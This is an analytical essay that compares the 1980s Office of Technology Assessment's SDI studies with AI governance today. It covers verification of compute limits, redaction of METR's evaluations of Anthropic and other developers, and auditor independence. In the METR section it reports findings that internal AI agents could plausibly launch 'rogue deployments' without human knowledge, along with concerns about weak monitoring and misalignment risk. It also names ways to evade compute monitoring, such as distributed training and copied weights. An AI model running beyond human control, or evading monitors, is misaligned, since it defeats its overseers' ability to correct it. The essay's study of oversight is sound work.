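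Keeping a complete register would be difficult, even though a small number of factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, which makes them much easier to trace than most goods. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China the year before, despite American export controls, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for a run well above 10^25 operations. The range of the estimate is also far wider than the factor of 2 that worried the Senate in 1987.

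### What an inspector would probably miss

The main weakness of a limit on training operations is that training keeps getting more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2024 that the operations needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about an eighth as many in two years. Governments that wanted to keep the same abilities out of reach would have to keep lowering the limit, into the range where monitoring is hardest. A kiloton, by contrast, is a fixed amount of energy. Researchers can also share more efficient training methods in conversation, which satellites can't detect.

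A developer could also spread a training run over many sites, so that no single site would need to look unusual. This is the nearest AI equivalent of muffling a nuclear test. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on chips in several countries, connected by the internet. That run was far smaller than a frontier developer's, and splitting a run makes it somewhat less efficient.

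Copied weights are even harder to find. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running it for many users takes a lot of chips, so inspectors might notice heavy use of a stolen or forbidden model, but they could easily miss the copy itself.

START's stored missiles also have a counterpart in AI, the chips used to serve customers. An agreement that limited only training would leave each country with large stocks of these chips, which the country could switch to training within days. Under the Congressional Research Service's standard, monitors would then have to notice the switch and governments would have to respond before the training run ended, perhaps within three months. A limit on the number of chips in any one place might give governments more warning, but companies would resist it because it would also restrict their ordinary business.

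### Whether verification is feasible

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI development could fall to levels that nuclear negotiators had managed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), he and four colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. The layers include security features inside the chips, monitoring devices that inspectors attach to them, and whistleblower programs. A cheater would have to get past every layer. But Baker and his colleagues found that engineers had yet to build or seriously test many of the devices, so their argument concerns what governments could eventually do.

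Other supporters want much lower limits. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and bring even small clusters of advanced chips into monitored facilities. It would also restrict research into more efficient training. This is a logical response to falling training requirements, but it would require monitoring researchers' work as well as computer use.

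In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth set out the main reasons to doubt that an agreement on military AI could be verified. Two drones can look identical from outside even if only one has software that lets it choose its own targets. Even if an inspector read the code and was satisfied, the owner could install a different version the next day. They thought countries might do better to regulate things they could observe, such as a weapon's size or the computing hardware behind it.

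These views are more compatible than they first appear. Baker and his colleagues are fairly convincing about very large training runs, which need scarce chips and a lot of power, and Scharre and Lamberth are convincing about software that runs on ordinary machines. The hard cases fall between these two, and whether they matter depends on how dangerous a model trained on a few hundred hidden chips could be. In seismic monitoring, the similar question about small bombs had a clear answer because weapons designers knew roughly what a country could learn from a 1 kt test, but AI researchers have no comparable knowledge.

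### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have not published any agreement that would use these methods. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. The affirmation was not a treaty, and neither account described a way to verify it.

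Axios reported that the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

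A promise of human control is among the hardest to verify, because an inspector would have to examine the other side's command procedures. The incident channel requires much less trust, since each government can judge whether the other's reports are useful. A limit on very large training runs would be easier to verify than a promise of human control, but neither government has published such a limit.

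OTA thought negotiators could agree on an initial limit before they were able to monitor the one they ultimately wanted. It described a phased approach in which countries would first limit nuclear tests to 10 kt, which existing methods could already monitor, and build a network designed for 1 to 2 kt. They could then lower the limit as they learned what the network could do. Scientists had already begun to gain such experience. In May 1986, well before formal negotiations opened in Geneva, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's main test site. One station clearly recorded a 0.01 kt chemical explosion from 255 kilometers away. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try out monitoring devices on a few chips in each country before their governments agree on any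 limit.

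## Publishing conclusions drawn from secret evidence

OTA delivered its study of SDI to Congress at the end of August 1987, but the public could not read it until May 1988, and then only without its last three chapters. OTA and the Defense Department had spent most of that time arguing about how much OTA could publish. In 1984, OTA had faced a complaint that Ashton Carter's paper on beam weapons revealed too much. METR and other outside evaluators now have to settle with AI developers how much they can publish.

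### The three missing chapters

Because the August report was classified, OTA needed the Defense Department to agree on what a public version could contain. For about three months the two made little progress. In the report's preface, OTA complained that the wheels of bureaucracy turned very slowly, "when they turned at all." In late November SDIO stepped in, and its staff helped OTA revise the whole report until both considered it unclassified. After talks that lasted until the end of March 1988, the Defense Department accepted the first nine chapters but would not clear chapters 10 to 12, which covered how the Soviet Union might counter or attack the system.

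SDIO, which had more to lose from a critical report than anyone else in the Pentagon, had agreed that these chapters held no secrets. The objection came from elsewhere in the department. Without naming anyone, OTA wrote that "some in the Defense Department" apparently thought no unclassified discussion could let readers understand the issues and judge for themselves. OTA disagreed, writing that the chapters were general and contained nothing adversaries did not already know, so withholding them only "stifles rational public debate" about missile defense in the United States.

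A list of weaknesses can be sensitive even if every item on it is public, because an enemy can learn from it which ones analysts with secret access took seriously. This counterargument is reasonable, but it applies mostly to specific tactics and numbers, which OTA said it had left out. SDIO's agreement makes OTA's account easier to believe.

OTA printed the tables of contents of the missing chapters at the end of the volume and their main conclusions in chapter 1, so readers could see which topics OTA had covered and what it had concluded, but not why. Critics such as the Heritage Foundation could argue with the reasoning in OTA's chapter on software, which ran to about 30 pages. Readers had only OTA's finding and SDIO's disagreement on the satellites' survival, without the analysis behind either. Members of Congress could read the classified chapters but could not freely discuss them in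 public.

### The leak accusation of 1984

A congressional committee that wants to publish work based on secret information usually sends a draft to the agency concerned, which marks the classified parts so that the committee can remove them. According to Warner, OTA did not do this with Carter's paper. In March 1984 Carter and Peter Sharfman gave a draft to a senior official in the Army's missile defense program and asked him whether it was accurate and contained anything sensitive. He passed it to his security manager, and on April 10 he returned it and told them it contained sensitive material that belonged to the Energy Department and the Pentagon's SDI office. Carter and Sharfman never asked the SDI office to clear the paper and apparently never consulted the Energy Department. Senator Larry Pressler released it two weeks later. Carter had time to remove the material, but it is unclear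 whether he did.

A Livermore scientist complained to Senator Ted Stevens, the vice chairman of OTA's Board, that the paper had "revealed concepts or analyses which have never been published in open literature." He said the people Carter interviewed had protected or classified that material. A group of senators led by James McClure asked the FBI to investigate OTA. The FBI replied that it needed a request from the Board or one of the agencies involved, and by November neither the Board nor any agency had made one.

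The Pentagon held its own inquiry. Warner reported that it found the Army office had advised OTA's analysts but that nobody at the Pentagon was "deliberately culpable in this matter." This cleared the Pentagon's staff but didn't settle whether the paper contained secrets. The Pentagon was reportedly reluctant to go further, because it would have had to publicly identify the sensitive passages and admit that its own offices had coordinated badly. The public therefore had no way to judge a serious accusation.

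By November 1984 OTA and the Pentagon were drafting a standard clearance procedure for every future OTA document that used sensitive Pentagon material. OTA needed one because it could not show that anyone with the authority to approve Carter's paper had done so. But a formal procedure gives an agency a way to hold up a report. The informal check of Carter's paper took a few weeks, while clearing the 1988 report took seven months, and OTA had to drop three chapters.

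### How METR publishes

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

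METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. None of them had the right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR began the public report by stating that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

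METR decided for itself what counted as important, and some details that supported its claims were removed without a note. It admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its choices. It rarely contested a company's cuts, and it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

The companies' right to leave silently may matter more than any of this. A company could withdraw without the public finding out until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. A company that expected to look bad would have had the most reason to leave, so a study on these terms could make the industry look safer than it is.

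### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk reports. The first was a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of a model's misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment but acknowledged that its own methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again saw a fuller text than the public did, with five extra passages.

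METR can agree with a developer's conclusion even when it finds the developer's evidence inadequate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was little evidence either way, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted that the risk was very low because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

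By August, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They were also not confident that METR's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

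Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of the report that were in its internal version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would have overrated the monitoring, however carefully they read it. The reviewers could at least tell the public that the withheld examples were unfavorable.

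Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, and did neither. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not independently check what the company might have left out of it.

### An assessment without its best evidence

METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and test scores. They concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would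 not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speedup, perhaps 80 percent.

METR could publish these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, much as OTA had listed the contents of its missing chapters. METR added that some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

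Outside readers can still check or dispute part of METR's argument, but not the evidence that persuaded METR most. Anthropic tracks its models with an index that combines scores from many tests, and METR estimated that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's two explanations were that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

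In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He may be right, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Publishing that evidence might therefore not remove the doubts.

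On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative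 than "less than two." Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its best estimate but hid how unsure the company was. The public learned of this uncertainty only because METR had read both versions and could report the difference.

### State secrets, trade secrets and dangerous information

Why something is secret affects how long it should stay secret and who should decide. Governments classify information to keep it from their enemies, so OTA could fairly ask whether those enemies already had it. Elected officials can usually see classified information even if voters can't.

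Trade secrets lose value as competitors catch up, so an AI company could agree to publish many of them after a year or two. But it also has a strong incentive to call embarrassing facts commercially sensitive. Pentagon officials could be tempted to classify such facts, but Congress could read what they withheld from the 1988 report. No public body has a comparable right to read everything an AI company withholds from an evaluator's report.

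Some information is dangerous no matter who owns it, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards against biological misuse. An evaluator should withhold it even if the developer doesn't ask. Instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous for a long time, but sometimes the danger passes sooner. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before publishing, and an evaluator who finds a hole in a developer's monitoring could do the same.

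American law also treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone thinks of them, even outside the government. In 1979 the government used that law to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, whose author said he had worked out its contents from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Secrecy is hard to defend once enough people can work out the information for themselves, and Carter made much the same argument for basing his paper on well-known physics.

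Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's reason for the November redactions is harder to classify. Withholding information that could speed up other developers protects Anthropic's lead, but it could also slow a race that many people, including Anthropic's chief executive, consider dangerous. Both motives may be real, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

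### Making redactions less harmful

The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to state whether the redactions matter. METR did this informally in 2025 after publishing its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. In an online comment, METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the cuts had affected its conclusions. For its November 2026 publications, METR had an agreed right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

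Such a statement is valuable because a company can mislead readers by removing findings, even if it adds nothing false. If an evaluator makes ten accurate findings, five favorable to the company and five unfavorable, and the company may remove any five, the public could see only the favorable ones. A note that the cuts were important would warn readers, and a note that the missing findings were mostly unfavorable would be better. But readers would still have to trust the evaluator's judgment of what is important, and they couldn't examine the evidence.

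Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks this asks too much of readers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists should have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, and should be able to judge everything else from the evidence themselves. If evaluators publish only verdicts, she says, nobody can tell a careful investigation from an overly friendly one. OTA made nearly the same complaint about its missing chapters. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Six weeks after her essay appeared, METR published the November assessment without most of its best evidence, so even an evaluator whose staff care about transparency may not be able to publish the evidence it wants to.

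Another remedy is to give officials the full version, as OTA did in 1987. Mowshowitz accepted the November redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but thought Congress should want to see the whole text, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. The Food and Drug Administration already works this way. It sees drug companies' confidential data, including trade secrets it may not publish, and releases reviews that explain its decisions.

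This puts the evidence in front of people who can act on it, but they need staff who can understand it. In 1984 only a handful of committee staff held clearances as high as Carter's. Each copy also gives thieves another target. METR's *Updates* for August 2026 report that attackers stole one of its access keys, for public models, and later probed its systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information, but a company could reasonably ask whether a congressional office would be as lucky.

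The evaluator can also insist on controlling the text. OTA controlled its own conclusions, and METR controlled the text of the public Frontier Risk Report, except for facts that companies had given it in confidence. METR did not have this control in October 2026, when Anthropic held a veto but chose not to use it. An unused veto can still do harm, because reviewers who know that a company can block publication may soften a criticism before the company sees it.

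A developer needs some right to remove facts from the published report, or it will stop sharing them. The best compromise is probably to let it cut specific facts but not the evaluator's conclusions or the statement of how much the cuts matter. It should also have to say early whether it is staying in the study, and the public should know if it leaves.

That still leaves disputes over particular facts, which OTA and the Pentagon had no good way to settle in 1987. Since 1995, a panel of officials from several US agencies has heard appeals against the government's classification decisions, and it has often released material that an agency wanted to keep secret. AI evaluators have nobody to appeal to. A contract could name an arbiter whom both sides trust and give the company a fixed period, such as 30 days, to justify each cut. If the company missed the deadline, the evaluator could publish.

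## Staying independent of those with a stake in the result

The Defense Department could delay OTA's 1988 report because it controlled the classified information in it. In 1984 the department had asked OTA to withdraw Carter's paper on beam weapons, which was already public. OTA refused and went on to publish two more critical studies of missile defense. But OTA depended on Congress for its funding, which Congress ended in 1995.

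### The request to withdraw Carter's paper

OTA hired Carter, an MIT researcher who had worked there before, in 1983 because it expected Congress to ask about missile defense after President Reagan's speech that March. In November, when Carter was about halfway through, Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, asked OTA to publish his findings before their committee held hearings the next April. Warner, who wrote as a critic of OTA, gives the fullest account of what followed. The preface to Carter's paper confirms the early part, including the senators' request and the Board's order on March 22, 1984 for a full assessment of missile defense.

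At the Board's meeting that day, before Carter's paper had come out, Senator Ted Stevens worried that OTA's director, John Gibbons, might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the agency by taking up such partisan subjects.

OTA sent the paper to Board members on Monday, April 23. They usually received such papers at least three days before release, but Pressler released this one on Tuesday. At the Foreign Relations Committee's hearing on Wednesday, Gibbons read long passages from the paper and seemed to endorse Carter's main conclusion. Several commentators then cited the paper as OTA's official view. The preface explained that a background paper differs from a full assessment, but Gibbons had made the difference easy to overlook.

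On June 4 William Taft, the deputy secretary of defense, asked OTA to withdraw the paper. The Pentagon complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions." Gibbons asked three people to review the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms. They were Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general known for his studies of nuclear strategy; William Perry, who had run the Pentagon's research under President Jimmy Carter; and Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the physics behind the laser. All three praised the paper and advised Gibbons by telephone not to withdraw it. He wrote to the Board in July, and OTA left the paper in circulation.

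Simon Worden, who defended the Pentagon's critique, also wrote that the reviewers had stood by Carter, so Warner's account of the outcome is probably right. At least one of the critics' technical objections was sound, but Gibbons had asked whether to withdraw the paper, and the error didn't justify that because Carter's conclusion still stood. Still, OTA could have defended the paper better than it did with three telephone calls, by publishing the unclassified objections with a reply to each and correcting any wrong figures.

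### The charges of bias

Warner's main complaint was that OTA had chosen people whose views it already knew. In April 1984, the month Carter's paper came out, Carter co-chaired a forum on space defense for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI. Warner also called all three of Gibbons's reviewers unsympathetic to missile defense, though the only evidence he gave was Townes's public opposition to SDI. Townes, Perry and Carter were defense insiders. Townes had led studies of MX basing for Reagan's defense secretary, and Perry and Carter each later became secretary of defense. Still, someone who supports a strong military can already have made up his mind about SDI. Gibbons's answer to the Pentagon would have been more persuasive if at least one reviewer had been known to favor the program.

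Warner found the same pattern elsewhere. In January 1984 OTA held a workshop on arms control in space under McGeorge Bundy, who had called Reagan's speech one of the most irresponsible a president had made in the nuclear age. At least nine of the other 24 participants had publicly criticized SDI, and Warner could identify only one clear supporter. The panel for OTA's 1985 assessment included Carter, and Warner counted about four opponents of SDI on it for every sympathizer. The project's manager, Thomas Karas, had written a book that dismissed space lasers as protection against nuclear war. But Warner conceded in a footnote that OTA might be moving toward balance, because the panel included several people who liked the idea of SDI.

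Whether a four-to-one split is unfair depends on what the panel is supposed to represent. If four in five qualified physicists doubted that SDI would work, an evenly divided panel would have exaggerated the support for it. But assessors who choose experts by reputation can mistake their own circle for the whole profession. The engineers working on SDI had the most reason to favor it, but they also knew the latest results.

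According to Warner, OTA's advisory council, mostly outside experts, also told Gibbons it was dissatisfied with Carter's paper and did not want another like it. The council's chairman, Charles Kimball, praised OTA's "high-quality work" under Gibbons in one of the agency's annual reports. This doesn't contradict Warner, since Kimball could have admired the agency's work in general and still disliked one paper.

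It was fair to criticize the paper's lack of Board approval, even though OTA had followed its own rules. Without that approval, no Republican on the Board had any responsibility for defending the paper. Warner wanted to require Board approval for every publication. He also proposed letting advisory panels veto anything they considered biased, letting dissenting panelists publish their comments, and having OTA print the sponsor's comments in an appendix.

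The veto was a bad idea because OTA's 1988 panel included executives of companies that hoped to build SDI, and a veto could have let them suppress findings that threatened their business. Printing dissents and replies avoids this danger and lets readers judge the objections themselves. OTA did something similar in 1988 when it reported SDIO's disagreements alongside its own findings.

### What protected OTA

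Gibbons could refuse Taft's request because the Defense Department did not control OTA's budget or choose its director, who served a six-year term. Such independence is less common than it may seem. The National Academies, for example, work mainly for federal agencies, which pay for their studies, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020).

The two-party Board also gave OTA powerful allies. By 1988 it included the chairs of several major committees. In Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, explained that the agency never had to use its subpoena power. When another agency was reluctant to hand over information, Board members could step in and, if necessary, have their own committees issue the subpoena. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who joined the Board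 in 1987, later vouched that the Board made OTA follow its procedures on every project.

OTA's 1988 panel was also harder to dismiss than the January 1984 workshop. Its members included David Parnas, who had resigned from SDIO's computing panel in protest, and a former chief scientist of SDI. Panelists with such different views were unlikely to miss the same mistakes, and either side could have complained publicly if OTA had misrepresented its arguments.

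Finally, OTA avoided telling Congress what to do. Blair recalled that it made recommendations in its first assessment, decided this was probably a mistake, and never made them again. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes a 1991 project by the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the centrist Brookings Institution. The project found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, and attributed this largely to OTA's efforts to avoid firm positions on policy.

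OTA's wish to appear fair could also create problems. In May 1988, after newspapers had reported that SDI would "likely" fail, Gibbons and SDIO's director, General James Abrahamson, signed a joint letter to the Washington Post explaining that a "significant probability" of failure did not mean that failure was likely. The correction was accurate, but two months later the Heritage Foundation cited the letter to support its claim that the chances of failure were "remote," which OTA had never said. Gibbons would have done better to write alone and repeat OTA's phrase, a probability "large enough to take seriously."

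### Why Congress closed OTA

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994, for the first time in 40 years, and promised to shrink the government, including Congress's own staff. Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion, according to *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (American Institute of Physics, 1995). Eliminating OTA would save $22 million, about a tenth of the planned cut and less than 1 percent of the legislative budget. The agency closed on September 30, 1995. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) reported that OTA was still working on studies in its last days.

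Several people who knew OTA have said that its SDI studies contributed to its closure. In *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), Granger Morgan, an engineer who once worked at OTA, says it got into trouble "in part" because of its highly visible work on subjects like Star Wars. Physics Today reported that many Republicans saw a partisan slant in the SDI assessments, especially in OTA's doubts about the X-ray laser. As late as December 2019, a Republican congressman at a House hearing brought up Warner's 1984 paper as a reason to distrust OTA.

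The studies were visible. Shuger noted in *How to revolutionize Washington with 140 people* that the 1988 findings made the front page in Washington, and suggested that OTA might already have defeated SDI. Coates cited the Star Wars controversy in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* as a rare case in which OTA clearly affected a decision. SDI's opponents also relied heavily on OTA. Lakoff and York (1989), whose book *A Shield in Space?* called SDI "misplaced faith," said they had "all but plundered" OTA's three studies. A Republican who knew OTA's work mainly from quotations by SDI's opponents could easily have concluded that OTA was on their side.

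But there are good reasons to doubt that SDI was the main cause. Blair, who was there, doesn't think it was the most significant one. Just after the closure, Morgan wrote that OTA was small and "got lost in the dust" of a rush to downsize. Complaints of bias were also older than SDI. Marjorie Holt, a Republican congresswoman, left the Board in 1977 because she thought Senator Edward Kennedy dominated it, while critics on the left called OTA a rubber stamp for the White House. An article republished by Bunk, a history website, traces charges of bias and duplication to *Fat City*, a 1980 book about government waste.

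OTA's budget is weak evidence for the same conclusion. It grew from $14.84 million in 1984 to $22 million in 1995, roughly keeping up with inflation, so Congress did not punish the agency financially in the years after the SDI reports. However, Democrats controlled the House for that whole period and would probably have blocked any attempt to close OTA, so its survival until 1995 doesn't show that Republicans had forgiven it.

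The arguments people made for closing OTA in 1995 were mostly about money and duplication. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics' central claim was that other organizations already did OTA's work. Congressional Quarterly called OTA "the sacrificial lamb of the legislative branch," an American Institute of Physics news service reported. Blair agrees that the closure was partly symbolic, because it let Republicans say they had abolished an entire agency. GAO also lost 39 percent of its staff between 1992 and 1998, but it was too large and too useful to close.

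Blair put more weight on OTA's lack of supporters. It served committees, so most ordinary members had little contact with it. When about a third of the membership changed in 1995, many of the new members didn't know what OTA was. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, quoted in Cato Unbound, also found that OTA had a less established role in making policy than the other support agencies. OTA's neutrality protected its reputation but gave few members a strong reason to defend the agency. Some Republicans who knew it well, including Grassley and Representative Amo Houghton, did so.

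The SDI studies probably made it easier for Republicans to choose OTA for closure, especially for leaders like Newt Gingrich, who described its staff as mostly liberal Democrats. OTA would have been in serious danger even without the studies. The sponsor's allies could only complain about OTA in 1984, but they controlled its budget by 1995. Its closure shows that an assessor can be completely independent of a sponsor and still depend on whoever pays for its work.

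### Whom AI evaluators depend on

Most private AI evaluators have less protection than OTA did in 1984. The usual arrangements compare like this:

| | OTA's study of SDI | Private AI evaluator | Government AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Congress | Usually the developer | The government, usually with the developer's consent |
| Who pays? | Congress | Donors, developers or both | Taxpayers |
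| Who grants access? | The Defense and Energy Departments, under pressure from Congress | The developer | Usually the developer |
| Who can end the work? | Congress | The developer or the donors | The government or the developer |

In 2025 METR said it had not accepted payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although some had given it free access and computing credits. Refusing payment helps, but evaluators also need access to future models. Brundage and colleagues warn that this need can put implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that might jeopardize their access. METR has admitted that it rarely contested companies' cuts to its Frontier Risk Report, which suggests that such pressure exists.

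Donors can have a stake too. Much of the charitable money for AI safety comes from people who already think AI is very dangerous, so a developer could complain about an evaluator they fund much as Warner complained about Carter. The evaluator can best respond by publishing enough of its method and evidence for skeptics to check, but developers' own confidentiality rules often prevent this.

Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes don't name the evaluators they used. This makes it hard to tell whether a developer has hired several evaluators and publicized only the most favorable one. OpenAI has taken a first step by publishing excerpts from its agreements for testing before release.

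People also move between evaluators and developers. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, left in 2025 and joined Anthropic. Former employees know where a company's weak points are likely to be. But they may own its shares, and evaluators who hope to work for a developer have a reason not to offend it. OTA had this problem too. One of the panelists for its 1988 report became SDIO's chief scientist before the report came out.

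### Rules for keeping auditors independent

Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no direct stake in a company they audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose any shares they hold in it. They want public registers of conflicts of interest, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a friendly auditor. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditors would record the companies' objections, much as Warner wanted OTA to record the Pentagon's.

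Brundage and colleagues also say that an audit firm should not depend heavily on any one client. Other industries usually limit a single client to 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. Even at 15 percent, a firm needs at least seven clients. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and no single auditor is likely to work for all of them, so a firm that specialized in frontier AI would almost certainly exceed the limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

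Limits of this kind don't solve the basic problem that the company chooses and pays its own auditor. In 2013 Esther Duflo and colleagues published good evidence that this matters, from a two-year experiment on pollution audits at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory hired its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions.

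The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a judgment about whether an AI model is likely to deceive people. Still, auditors who had worked for years under the old system became much more honest when their incentives changed, which suggests that the incentives had been a large part of the problem.

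Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers for AI audits: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large business customers, or a levy on the whole industry. They don't yet recommend any of these, but they wanted progress toward a replacement by the end of 2026. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer pays only up to its policy limit, so it has little financial reason to study a disaster far larger than that. Business customers care more about whether a product works for them than about harm to strangers. A levy seems best suited to catastrophic risks, as long as the developers paying it can't choose the auditors.

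### Cost and expertise

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level of assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more. The two highest levels, which are not yet feasible, could cost several million dollars a year. OTA's reports were also expensive, averaging $500,000 in 1984, or roughly $1.5 million today. But such audits would be a small expense for the largest developers. Auditing ten companies twice a year at $1 million per audit would cost $20 million a year, slightly less than OTA's last budget even before adjusting for inflation.

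The objection about cost is stronger for small companies. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some might give up on a product because they couldn't afford even a basic audit. They would apply the more expensive audits only to the companies closest to the frontier. That seems reasonable, although the rule would need regular updates as cheaper models catch up.

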